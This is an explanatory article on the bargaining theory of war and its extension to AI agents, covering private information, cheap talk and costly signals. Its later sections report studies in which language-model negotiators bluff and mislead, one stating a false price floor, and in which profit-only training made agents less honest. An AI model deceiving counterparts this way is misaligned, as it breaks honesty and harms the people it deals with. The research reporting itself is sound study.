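# Rationalist explanations of war and costly conflict between AI agents

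## Why costly fights are a puzzle

The rationalist theory of war, which many political scientists call the bargaining theory of war, tries to explain why states fight when fighting destroys things that both of them value. A war kills people and uses up resources, so it leaves less to divide than there was before. Two governments with a rough idea of how a war would end should do better by agreeing on something like that outcome at the outset and keeping what the war would have consumed, yet wars recur. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the usual statement of this puzzle and argues that most of the standard explanations of war don't solve it.

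Fearon's question, why the parties could not settle their dispute with smaller losses, is now the standard one in textbooks. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) contrasts it with an older view in which war was a means to victory, the winner's gains outweighed its losses, and identifying the motive was enough to explain the war. But when researchers counted all the pairs of states that could have fought, they found that most had not, including some with serious conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is therefore necessary for war but not sufficient.

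The same question arises outside international politics. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares the puzzle of war to the Hicks paradox about strikes, named after the economist John Hicks. A strike costs the workers wages and the firm output, yet the two sides could have signed the eventual contract on the first day. Fearon draws a parallel with lawsuits that go to trial. Wars, strikes and trials are all cases of *costly conflict*, an outcome that leaves every party worse off than some available settlement would have.

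### The bargaining range

Two parties, A and B, dispute a stake of size 1, such as a territory, a market or a sum of money. They can divide it by agreement, with A getting a share x and B getting 1 − x, or they can fight over it. Suppose for now that each party values a share by its size. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins, and both costs are greater than zero.

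A's expected payoff from fighting is the chance of winning times the whole stake, less the cost:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

For B the same calculation gives 1 − p − cB. These two numbers are the parties' *reservation values*, the worst settlement each would accept rather than fight. A prefers a settlement to fighting whenever x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, whenever x is less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer any settlement between p − cA and p + cB to fighting, and this set of settlements is the *bargaining range*.

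The range is never empty, because it always includes the settlement x = p, which divides the stake in proportion to each party's probability of winning. Under that settlement, A receives p instead of the p − cA it would expect from fighting, and B receives 1 − p instead of 1 − p − cB, so each party gains the cost it avoids. The full range runs from p − cA to p + cB, a width of cA + cB, except that it is cut off at 0 or 1 if either end would fall beyond those limits.

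A change in relative strength shifts the range but doesn't close it. With costs of 0.1 on each side and even odds, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, it runs from 0.8 to 1. B now faces much worse terms, but still prefers some of them to a fight it would probably lose. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

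Fearon gives the example of two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so neither should accept less than $30 in bargaining. Any whole-dollar split that gives each person between $31 and $69 makes both better off than fighting.

The model's costs are relative to the value of what is at stake. If the two people fought over $1,000 and fighting still cost each of them $20, the range would run from $480 to $520. It would still be $40 wide, but only 4 percent of the prize. So cA is small when fighting would cost A little or when A values the prize highly, and it can be large even in a war that would do little damage if A has little to gain from winning. The term cA therefore reflects A's *resolve*, its willingness to fight over an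 issue given its costs and what it stands to gain.

Fearon's proof also covers parties who do not value a share in proportion to its size, as long as each prefers more to less, has no sudden jumps in how it values shares, and does not like gambling for its own sake. If the parties dislike risk, the range of splits they both prefer to fighting is wider, and it exists even if fighting costs nothing. Suppose each party values a fraction x of $100 at the square root of x. A costless fight for the whole $100 at even odds is then worth 0.5 to each, the same as a certain $25. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each of them between $25 and $75 to fighting.

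Fearon shows that acceptable settlements exist, but not which one the parties will reach. Their interests are opposed on that choice, since each would like to have the $38 between the $31 and the $69. This need not lead to a fight under *complete information*, where each party knows the other's payoffs and options as well as its own. If A can make a single final offer, A claims all but the $30 or so that B would accept, and B accepts it.

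### Before and after the fact

Economists call an outcome inefficient when another outcome would have been better for everyone involved. A fight can be inefficient when judged after the fact (ex post) or beforehand (ex ante), and Fearon's argument depends on this distinction.

Suppose that A fights for the $100 and wins. A ends up with $80 and B is $20 out of pocket. If B had handed over the $100 without a fight, A would have had $100 and B would have lost nothing, so each would have been $20 better off. This is true even though A may well call the fight a success, since no settlement in the bargaining range would have given it as much as $80. The same reasoning applies if B wins. A fight is inefficient after the fact as long as both sides pay something to fight, however little. Fearon allows one exception, for parties who enjoy fighting for its own sake.

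Before a war, nobody knows who will win, so each side compares a settlement with a gamble. Both sides know in advance that fighting would be costly, and they can share what they would save by settling. These savings create a range of settlements that both would prefer to war, even when leaders see war as a worthwhile gamble. According to Fearon, most historians and political scientists believed instead that there was often nothing to explain, because leaders had wanted many or most wars as costly but worthwhile gambles, and no agreement could have satisfied both sides in such cases.

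A leader can therefore want a war even when there is a settlement the same leader would prefer. Fearon asks what keeps the parties from reaching it.

### Explanations that leave the puzzle standing

The most familiar explanation of war, that its expected benefits exceeded its expected costs, doesn't show why the two sides failed to settle. In a formal version that Fearon credits to the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, war can be rational if both sides expect more from fighting than from remaining at peace. The $100 example meets a condition of this kind, since fighting is worth $30 to each person after costs and walking away is worth nothing. But both would still rather split the money evenly, so the calculation should compare fighting with a settlement.

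The puzzle remains even when one party has a real grievance. Suppose A starts with $10 of the $100 and B with $90. Fighting would leave each with $30 on average, so A would gain $20 and has good reason to threaten a fight. But B would do better to raise A's share to $40 and keep $60. The grievance explains why A makes a demand, but not why the two would fight over it. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) therefore gives two prerequisites for war between rational parties. At least one side must expect to gain from fighting, and bargaining must fail.

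Another common explanation is anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states that could make and enforce law. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist most closely associated with the argument, wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it." Fearon accepts that anarchy makes force possible and encourages fear of it. But even when nothing prevents war, its costs give states a reason to avoid it, so anarchy does not by itself explain why they fight when less costly ways of dividing things are available. The security dilemma, in which the weapons one state buys for its own protection make its neighbor less safe, is similarly incomplete. It may well explain an arms race, but as usually stated it does not address whether there are bargains that would avoid a war, or what makes them unattainable.

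Another explanation is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks now because it expects a rising rival to attack later. Fearon finds two gaps in this explanation. First, the rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has a strong incentive to offer enough concessions, now and in the future, to make an attack not worthwhile. Second, if war will be as wasteful later as it is today, it is unclear why the declining state should expect one later. Fearon does eventually give both anarchy and preventive motives a role in explaining war, but only because a state may be unable to bind itself to a deal.

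Two other standard arguments come closer to explaining costly fights. One is that leaders misjudge the balance of power, and the other is that they misjudge how willing the opponent is to fight. Either mistake could cause the parties to miss a settlement that both would have accepted. But these arguments do not explain why leaders who stand to lose so much from a mistake do not clear it up by talking.

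These objections amount to a test. An explanation of a fight is *rationalist*, in the sense that matters here, only if it identifies what stops parties who weigh their costs and risks from finding, or agreeing on, a settlement that both prefer. Fearon finds three candidates that pass:

- *private information*, something that one party knows about its strength, costs or values and the other does not, together with a reason to misrepresent it;
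- a *commitment problem*, in which a settlement fails because at least one party would later gain by breaking it;
- *indivisibility*, where the stake can be settled in only a few ways and perhaps none of them lies in the bargaining range. Fearon considers this one logically sound but less convincing.

Jackson and Morelli keep all three of Fearon's explanations and add two more: leaders whose incentives differ from those of the people they represent, and disputes among many parties in which every possible agreement can be blocked by some coalition. Fearon deliberately left out such leaders. He thought they were very important in practice, but he first wanted to know how a war could start between states that each act as a single rational decision-maker.

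### What the result assumes

Fearon lists three substantive assumptions behind the bargaining range. One is that there is a single true probability that A would win, and that both parties know this. They may not know what the probability is, and their estimates may differ. If both are optimistic, their reservation values can add up to more than the whole stake, in which case they see no bargaining range even though one still exists. Explanations of conflict based on private information or overconfidence start from this possibility.

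The parties must also not be risk-seeking, meaning that each likes half of the stake at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception. None of his three mechanisms relaxes the assumption directly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the assumption matters less than Fearon supposed. Suppose two parties value a share x at x squared, so that half the stake is worth only a quarter of the whole. With even odds and costs of 0.2, fighting is worth 0.3 to each, and each would insist on about 55 percent of the stake, so no fixed division satisfies both. But tossing a coin for the whole stake is worth 0.5 to each, which is better than fighting for it at the same odds. They need some assurance that the loser of the toss will give up the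 stake, which for Powell makes the case a commitment problem.

Finally, the stake must be divisible, so that some settlement always falls within the bargaining range. The indivisibility explanation drops this assumption. Fearon doubts that many stakes are indivisible by nature, since parties can usually add money or other issues to the bargain.

Commitment problems can arise even when all three assumptions hold. They concern the derivation's unstated assumption that the parties will carry out a settlement once they have agreed on it. The range contains the settlements that both parties would prefer to a fight if they could count on them, but there may be many that they cannot count on.

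### Parties without hostility

In the model, each party's payoff depends only on its own share and its own costs, so neither gains from the other's suffering. Each wants the entire stake, which makes their interests as opposed as a dispute over a fixed sum allows, but this alone does not produce a fight. Modeling spite would require adding a term to a party's payoff that rises as the other party loses. That term would offset part of the party's own costs of fighting and so narrow the bargaining range. Fearon's mechanisms can lead to war even without spite, so a fight is weak evidence that anyone wanted to do harm.

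The parties in the bargaining model can be AI agents as well as states or people. A *language-model agent* is an AI system built on a large language model that makes offers and sends messages for itself or for a principal. The bargaining model applies to such an agent if it has something to gain from a deal and something to lose without one. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's puzzle to future AI systems with general abilities. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tests bargaining between present-day agents, reporting 15,000 negotiations in which five leading models acted as buyers and sellers, each with a private reservation price. Some accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal, so it makes sense to check whether an agent respects its own reservation value before applying the bargaining model to it.

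## Private information and the incentive to mislead

With complete information, A can work out the most that B would concede, demand it, and get it. But A rarely knows this much, and Fearon's first explanation of war begins there. B's cost of fighting reflects its resolve, which outsiders find hard to observe. Historians often explain particular wars as misjudgments of resolve. On such accounts, North Korea misjudged American willingness to defend South Korea, and the United States then misjudged Chinese willingness to defend the North.

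### The take-it-or-leave-it model

In Fearon's model, A demands a share x of the stake, and B either accepts, keeping 1 − x, or fights. Both sides know A's probability of winning, p, and A's cost of fighting, cA. B also knows its own cost, cB, but A knows only how likely each possible value of cB is.

B moves last, so its choice is simple. It fights when A demands more than p + cB, the upper end of the bargaining range, or in other words when

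cB < x − p

Demanding exactly p is safe, because nobody's cost of fighting is below zero. A higher demand brings A more if B accepts, but it also raises the chance that B would rather fight. If F(x − p) is the probability that B's cost lies below x − p, A's expected payoff is

F(x − p) × (p − cA) + [1 − F(x − p)] × x

Suppose the odds are even (p = 0.5), A's cost is 0.1, and B's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4. If A demands 0.5 + d, the probability of a fight is d ÷ 0.4, or 2.5d, and A expects

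2.5d × 0.4 + (1 − 2.5d) × (0.5 + d) = 0.5 + 0.75d − 2.5d²

This is largest at d = 0.15. A therefore demands 0.65, B fights with probability 37.5 percent, and A expects about 0.556, compared with 0.5 from the safe demand. A would gain nothing by demanding slightly more. Another 0.01 would give A an extra 0.01 in the 62.5 percent of cases where B accepts, but this would be cancelled out by another 2.5 percent of cases turning into fights, in each of which A loses 0.25 by getting 0.4 instead of 0.65.

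Political scientists call this the risk-reward trade-off. On average, A gains from it and B loses, with B's expected payoff falling from 0.5 to about 0.378. B loses more than twice what A gains, and the difference of about 0.066 is the average waste from fighting. Each of these fights was avoidable. For example, if B's cost is 0.1, both sides would have preferred any settlement that gave A between 0.4 and 0.6 to a fight. But A can't tell this opponent from one with a cost of 0.3, which gives up 0.65 without a fight and would have given up almost 0.8.

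In this example the probability of a fight is (0.4 − cA) ÷ 0.8. It is 25 percent if A's cost is 0.2, zero if A's cost is 0.4 or more, and approaches 50 percent as A's cost approaches zero. Fearon proves more generally that, for a broad range of beliefs about B's cost, A's best demand carries some risk of war whenever A's own cost is small enough. The two sides agree about p throughout, so war does not require disagreement about who would win, although such disagreement can also cause war.

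The model gives A only one demand and assumes that a refusal means war. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, ask what happens without these restrictions. They start with a simpler case in which B's cost is either low (cL) or high (cH). A makes the risky demand, p + cH, if the probability that B's cost is high exceeds

(cL + cA) ÷ (cH + cA)

If A's cost of war is 0.1 and B's is either 0.1 or 0.3, the threshold is 50 percent. Only a high-cost B accepts the risky demand, so A learns from acceptance that B's cost is high. A doesn't then demand more, because p + cH is already the most that a high-cost B will give up.

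After a refusal, A would like to return with a softer demand. But if B expected a softer demand, a high-cost B would also refuse the first one and wait. Fey and colleagues find that letting A continue to bargain after a refusal changes the outcome, partly because A can weaken B by postponing B's option to fight. This effect shrinks as the parties lose less from delay, and in the limit they behave as they do in the one-demand game.

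### Why asking does not help

A could ask B how costly a fight would be for B. Fearon adds this to the model by letting B announce anything it likes before A chooses its demand. The announcement is *cheap talk*, a statement that has no direct effect on payoffs and binds no one.

Suppose A believed whatever B announced. If B had a cost of 0.3 and admitted it, A would demand about 0.8 and B would keep 0.2. If B instead claimed a cost of 0.05, A would demand about 0.55 and B would keep 0.45. B does best by announcing whatever brings the smallest demand, regardless of its true cost. Since B would announce the same thing at any cost, the announcement carries no information, A still demands 0.65, and the probability of a fight stays at 37.5 percent. This also hurts a B whose cost really is low, because A can't tell its true claim from a false one.

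Fearon proves the result for equilibria in which A does not choose at random among several demands. He conjectures that it holds for other equilibria too and reports finding no counterexample. Talk can still be useful in some negotiations. Fearon cites work by the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which cheap talk credibly conveys that a party is willing to negotiate seriously, and this changes the terms of trade. Talk also becomes more informative when the parties will meet often enough for reputation to matter, or when B can send a *costly signal*, an action whose cost would deter a party that is bluffing.

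### Whether a better procedure would help

A theorem about trade gives some reason to doubt that replacing the take-it-or-leave-it offer with mediation or a longer negotiation would avoid the risk. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered a buyer and a seller who each know privately what a good is worth to them. They showed that, in general, no voluntary procedure that makes honesty worthwhile can guarantee a trade whenever trade would benefit both, unless someone outside subsidizes it. The seller wants to overstate its value and the buyer to understate its own. If exaggerating never made anyone lose a trade, both would always exaggerate, so the procedure has to let some beneficial trades fail.

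The theorem does not carry over directly to war, because both sides in a war know that a bargaining range exists, whereas in the trade problem the seller may value the good more than the buyer does, leaving no deal to make. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) therefore applies the same methods to a model of war in which either side can reject a settlement and fight at any stage.

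The main tool here is the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any negotiation, however complicated, there is a simple procedure that leads to the same outcome. Each side reports its private information, a fixed rule turns the reports into a settlement or a war, and neither side gains by lying. So if no such procedure always avoids war, no equilibrium of any negotiation does either.

Fey and Ramsay first suppose that the parties know p but not each other's costs. Peace is then possible because an arbitrator could propose that A get p and B get 1 − p. Both would accept, whatever their costs, since each would avoid the cost of fighting. In the numerical example, this is the even split that A passes up when it demands 0.65.

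But an arrangement that always keeps the peace has to ignore resolve. If it gave better terms to parties with low costs of fighting, parties with high costs would imitate them, because doing so would carry no risk of war. Fey and Ramsay show that when costs can be as low as zero, each side's expected settlement must equal its chance of winning, however resolved it is. So if more resolved parties expect to do better than less resolved ones, there must be some chance of war, whatever the procedure.

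Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose two sides dispute a stake worth 1, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. Evenly matched sides have even odds of winning, and a strong side beats a weak one nine times in ten. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength then has a 70 percent chance of winning. If each side's cost of fighting is 0.1, war is worth 0.6 to a strong side, so it will not settle for less on average. A procedure that never leads to war must offer a weak side the same average terms as a strong one, or the weak side would pose as strong. Both sides would therefore have to get at least 0.6 on average, which is impossible because their shares can't add up to more than 1.

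Fey and Ramsay prove this for every procedure with voluntary agreements, provided the two sides' combined costs are low enough. In the example, the combined costs are 0.2, below the limit of 0.4. They also show that a third party could restore peace by paying a subsidy. An arbitrator who can only make a proposal can restore peace when only costs are private, but not when strength is private and the costs of fighting are low.

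Their two historical examples follow the same division. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office had a reasonable idea of Germany's armaments but not of how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

### Warnings in 1914 and secrecy in 1904

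Fearon's cases show that private information can stay private because a state hides it or because its rival doesn't believe its warnings. In July 1914 German leaders secretly endorsed Austria-Hungary's plans to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had cabled his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Russia would have issued the same warnings whether it intended to fight or back down, so they did little to change German minds.

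The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also had reason to hide how firmly Germany stood behind Austria. Revealing it would make Germany look like the aggressor, which could lose him support from the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war and pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. As a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany already found it harder to back down. This is good evidence that incentives to mislead kept both sides misinformed, but weaker evidence that accurate information would have prevented the war, because Fearon also thinks that fear of Russia's growing power made Berlin more willing to risk one.

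In the war between Japan and Russia in 1904, the private information was about strength more than resolve. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew far more than outsiders about how a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. During negotiations over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, Russia made no real concessions, largely because its leaders believed that Japan would not dare to attack.

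Most historians of the Russo-Japanese War think Japan would have accepted a compromise, so it had reason to correct Russia's low estimate of its army. Simply saying that its army was stronger would not have persuaded Russia. Explaining in detail how it planned to win might have been more convincing, but it would also have helped Russia prepare and so reduced Japan's advantage. Fearon treats this as a plausible extension of his argument and acknowledges that he has not formally modeled it.

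### When agents can prove what they say

A government cannot prove to a rival that it has disclosed all of its deliberations. AI agents might come closer to doing so, for instance by letting a counterpart inspect a copy of them. Clifton considers whether future AI systems with this ability would avoid the problem of private information.

Under some conditions, being able to prove private information is enough to make all of it come out, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose the earlier numbers still hold, but A and B split the savings from peace evenly, based on what A believes B's cost to be. A B that proves a cost of cB gets 0.55 − cB/2, and A assumes that a silent B has the average cost of all silent Bs. At first that average is 0.2, so a silent B that settles gets 0.45. Every B with a cost below 0.2 does better by proving it. Once those Bs have done so, the average among the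 silent rises to 0.3, and Bs with costs between 0.2 and 0.3 also do better by proving theirs. This continues until only the B with the highest cost has nothing to gain from proving it, and A can infer that cost from its silence.

Unravelling depends on B getting better terms by proving its cost, which does not happen in the take-it-or-leave-it game. Once A knows B's cost, A demands 0.5 + cB, which leaves B with exactly what it would get by fighting. A silent B can always fight and get that much, so B never gains by disclosing. Two outcomes are then stable. In one, A takes silence as a sign of high costs, so every B may as well disclose. Nobody fights, and B averages 0.3. In the other, every B stays silent, A demands 0.65, and B fights 37.5 percent of the time. Even counting the fights, B averages 0.378, which is more than it gets when every B discloses.

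*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies disclosure more generally in cases like this, where a fully informed principal would set terms that leave the other party with only its reservation value. In some equilibria, the party that can disclose evidence is worse off than if it had none. AI agents that can prove their private information might therefore avoid fights in some settings but choose not to disclose in others, depending on who sets the terms afterward.

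Disclosure may also be unsafe, as it was for Japan. Clifton gives the example of a party whose military strength depends on a secret technology, and which may struggle to prove its strength without revealing that technology. One remedy is conditional disclosure, in which a party reveals its information only after the other has committed to a particular kind of agreement. The rival might promise to settle the dispute by a lottery whose odds match the true chances of winning a war, and not to use what it learns about the technology. AI agents might also let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what is needed to reach a bargain.

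Clifton cites a 2022 result by DiGiovanni and Clifton that agents capable of conditional disclosure and the matching commitments always have an efficient equilibrium. On this view, if private information stays hidden, it must be because conditional disclosure is not feasible. Feasibility is hard to achieve, because a complex system's willingness to fight may be impossible to establish without computationally intensive simulations of its behavior, and its counterpart may be unable to verify that the information it receives is genuine. Early systems might also fall behind their rivals if they took the time to build more transparent successors. The scheme relies on enforceable promises, so it solves the information problem only where the parties do not have a commitment problem. Even then, the agents might not settle on the efficient equilibrium, and in some experiments full disclosure has made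 outcomes worse.

### Bluffing among language-model agents

Today's language-model agents usually negotiate in text, which is cheap talk unless they can prove what they write. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of such agents haggle over ten inexpensive goods, such as rice, soap and canned tuna. Each agent had a reservation price, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would take. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

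The researchers varied who knew the other side's reservation price. An agent without this information knew only the range the price was drawn from. The researchers tested five models, each bargaining against itself: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model played 80 negotiations in each of the four conditions. GPT-5.2, with access to both reservation prices, then read the transcripts and scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). A score of 2 means the agent held back damaging information without misleading anyone. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the five models.

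| Who lacked the other's price | Deal rate | Buyer's share of the gains | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.988–1.00 | 50–56% | not scored |
| Buyer | 0.975–1.00 | 58–70% | seller 1.04–1.25 |
| Seller | 0.988–1.00 | 32–37% | buyer 1.01–1.26 |
| Both | 0.975–1.00 | 40–53% | seller 0.96–1.35, buyer 1.45–1.81 |

Every honesty score is below the neutral midpoint. The agents usually misled without stating an outright falsehood, but in one negotiation over a loaf of bread, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a reservation price of $1.32 wrote that it could not go below $2.30, and the buyer paid that price. The scores depend on the judgment of a single model, GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models graded.

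The uninformed side gained more than the informed side in all five models. In theory, an informed party should be able to take most of the gains, since it knows how far the other can go. Misleading the other side did not bring that advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the uninformed side's larger gains to anchoring, because the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious price and the informed agent conceded toward it.

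The untrained agents bluffed, but almost every negotiation still ended in a deal. The design made agreement easier because the experimenters drew the buyer's private value from a range that began where the seller's ended. For a kilogram of rice, for instance, the seller's range was $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's was $2.10 to $3.00. A profitable deal therefore always existed, and a price of $2.10, like the arbitrator's proposal in Fey and Ramsay's model, was acceptable to both sides whatever their private values. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply, because it concerns cases where the gains from trade are uncertain. The agents could also start with an extreme demand and retreat from it without penalty, which A cannot do in Fearon's game.

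Breakdowns became more common after training. The researchers took a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for its own share of the gains, with nothing for a failed negotiation and no separate reward for deceiving. They used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. A buyer trained to deal with an uninformed seller pushed prices down by about 0.45 of the available gains, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. The results for a seller trained to deal with an uninformed buyer were:

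| Change after training the seller | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Price, as a share of the gains | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Seller's honesty score | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Deal rate | −0.131 | −0.278 |
| Seller's profit, as a share of the gains | +0.31 | +0.18 |

The CISPO seller pushed its average price above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average. It also drove away more buyers than the GRPO seller did, and its profit rose less. A single model trained to play both roles against itself also closed fewer deals than the untrained model in the conditions where one side lacked information.

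This resembles the risk-reward trade-off because more aggressive demands won better terms but lost more deals. But it is not a clear example of Fearon's mechanism. In the condition the table describes, the seller knew the buyer's reservation price and could have named a price that the buyer would gain from accepting, so it did not lose deals by misjudging the reservation price. Training may have taught the model to ask for too much. The experiment does show that rewarding profit alone made an agent less honest and its negotiations more likely to end without a deal.

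In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiate how many units the buyer will order and what it will pay. The buyer knows whether demand for the product is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. A buyer facing high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low, because the seller would ask for more if it knew the truth. A buyer facing low demand has to prove that it is low.

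The agents' behavior broadly fits this logic. Liang and Xu classified the strategy behind each turn and averaged the results within each negotiation. Low-demand buyers tried to signal their type in 64.7 percent of turns, compared with 21.9 percent for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers mimicked the other type in 13.8 percent of turns, compared with 1.3 percent for low-demand buyers. But the agents did not adjust this behavior to the cost of delay as the theory predicts. High-demand buyers mimicked least when the instructions made them impatient, when they should have mimicked most.

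In these negotiations, private information was associated with delay much more than with failure to agree. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement in 98.9 percent of the main negotiations, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for fully rational players. Because each extra round reduced the value of a deal, the agents realized 66.2 percent of the possible gains, compared with 96.4 percent for rational players. Sellers' opening offers caused part of the delay. A rational seller would design its first offer to separate the two kinds of buyer, but the agents proposed an average of 60.5 units, close to the midpoint between high and low demand, and then haggled.

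Liang and Xu did not run a version in which the seller knew the buyer's demand, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the delay private information caused. The more capable models took longer, at 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest tier, but reached better contracts. The weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them, while the strongest tier never did. These losses look more like mistakes in calculating or following instructions than the result of a clever bluff, but an observer who saw only the final contract could easily confuse the two.

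## Tying hands and sinking costs as credible signals

A learned nothing from B's cheap talk about its resolve in the take-it-or-leave-it game. A costly signal can be informative, as long as a bluffer would not want to copy it. In the strict version of this condition in Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014), an unresolved party must prefer doing nothing to sending the signal, even if the signal would certainly make its rival give in. A car warranty works similarly. The maker of a reliable car can cheaply promise ten years of free repairs, but the maker of a bad one would pay for so many repairs that the promise would not be worth making.

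### Two ways to pay for a signal

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a government can make a threat costly. It *sinks costs* when it spends money up front that it cannot recover whatever happens next, for instance on mobilizing troops. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer a penalty if it backs down, for instance by making the threat so publicly that voters would punish a retreat. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying one's own hands back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to ask how states could make their commitments credible.

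Suppose a successful threat wins a concession worth 0.3. Three-quarters of rivals concede to a threat they believe, and the other quarter would rather fight, so they challenge every threat. A bluffer backs down when a rival challenges it and gets nothing. Before any signaling costs, a bluff is therefore worth

0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.225

A sunk cost deters bluffing once it reaches 0.225, the amount a bluffer expects to gain. A penalty for backing down has to be four times as large, or 0.9, because a bluffer incurs it only a quarter of the time.

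A sender that means its threat does better by tying its hands than by sinking costs, even though the penalty for backing down is larger than the sunk cost. Suppose fighting is worth 0.1 to the sender and backing down is worth 0. Its threat is then worth 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25. If it has to sink 0.225 to be believed, it keeps only 0.025. If it ties its hands, it keeps the full 0.25, because it fights whenever a rival challenges it and so never incurs the penalty.

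### Why tied hands carry more risk of war

So far the bluffer has always backed down when challenged, but a penalty of 0.9 for backing down can change that. A sender that would lose 0.5 by fighting would back down without the penalty, but with it would rather fight, because it loses less that way. Making the threat still gives this sender an expected gain of 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1. The threat is no longer a bluff, and a quarter of the time it leads to a war that the sender would have avoided by keeping quiet. The penalty deters only senders that would lose at least 0.9 by fighting. A sunk cost of 0.225 deters every sender that would rather back down than fight, so fewer senders make threats and fewer challenges lead to war.

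Fearon reaches the same conclusions in a more general model. Leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though being able to do so creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Slantchev calls a war that follows from tied hands "war with regret", because a leader who gambled that the opponent was weak, and was wrong, would like to take the threat back. If both sides tie their hands, two governments that would each have preferred to concede can end up at war.

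Sinking costs can make war less likely even when the cost is too small to stop all bluffing. In one of Slantchev's games, victory is worth 10 to the sender, and a rival that doubts the sender's resolve resists half of all threats. If escalating costs a weak sender 7, the rival resists only 15 percent of the time, and the probability of war falls by 70 percent. Weak senders bluff as often as before, but a successful bluff now gains them so little that a small chance of resistance keeps them from bluffing more. If escalating costs them 11, more than victory is worth, they never bluff and there is no war.

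Most real signals mix the two kinds of cost. Mobilizing an army costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive than backing down. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, models both effects and finds that bluffing can again occur in equilibrium. This may partly explain why the reasoning that rules out bluffs in Fearon's model does not rule them out in every real crisis, a question he leaves open.

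### The dispute over audience costs

Leaders who make a public threat and then back down suffer penalties called *audience costs*. Voters, generals or party elites may remove the leader, and foreign governments may stop believing the country's threats. Fearon suggests that these costs could explain why, in many crises, states seem to compete in making public commitments. Some political scientists argue that elections make democratic leaders' threats more credible, which would help explain why democracies rarely fight one another.

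The historical evidence for audience costs is weak. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, cites a 2012 study by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined a dozen great-power crises. He found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them, and found it hard to identify a case in which they played much of a role at all. This is harder to explain away than a shortage of punished leaders would be, because leaders who expect the public to punish empty threats should avoid making them.

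Slantchev gives several reasons why the mechanism might fail. The penalty has to make backing down worse than war, and losing an election may not be enough. The rival also has to notice and understand the commitment, and an autocrat may not believe that voters can constrain a foreign leader. A public threat may also put the rival's own honor at stake, so neither side can retreat without losing face.

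### How people read costly signals

Quek tested whether people find costlier threats more believable. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost that the threat carried for X, at one level from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly), and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

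Besides Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands, the experiments covered two kinds of cost that Quek adds. *Installment costs*, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, fall due in the future whatever the sender does. The sender pays *reducible costs* in advance but recovers some or all of them by carrying out the threat. Bomb shelters, for example, cost money now but reduce the losses from a later war.

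| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
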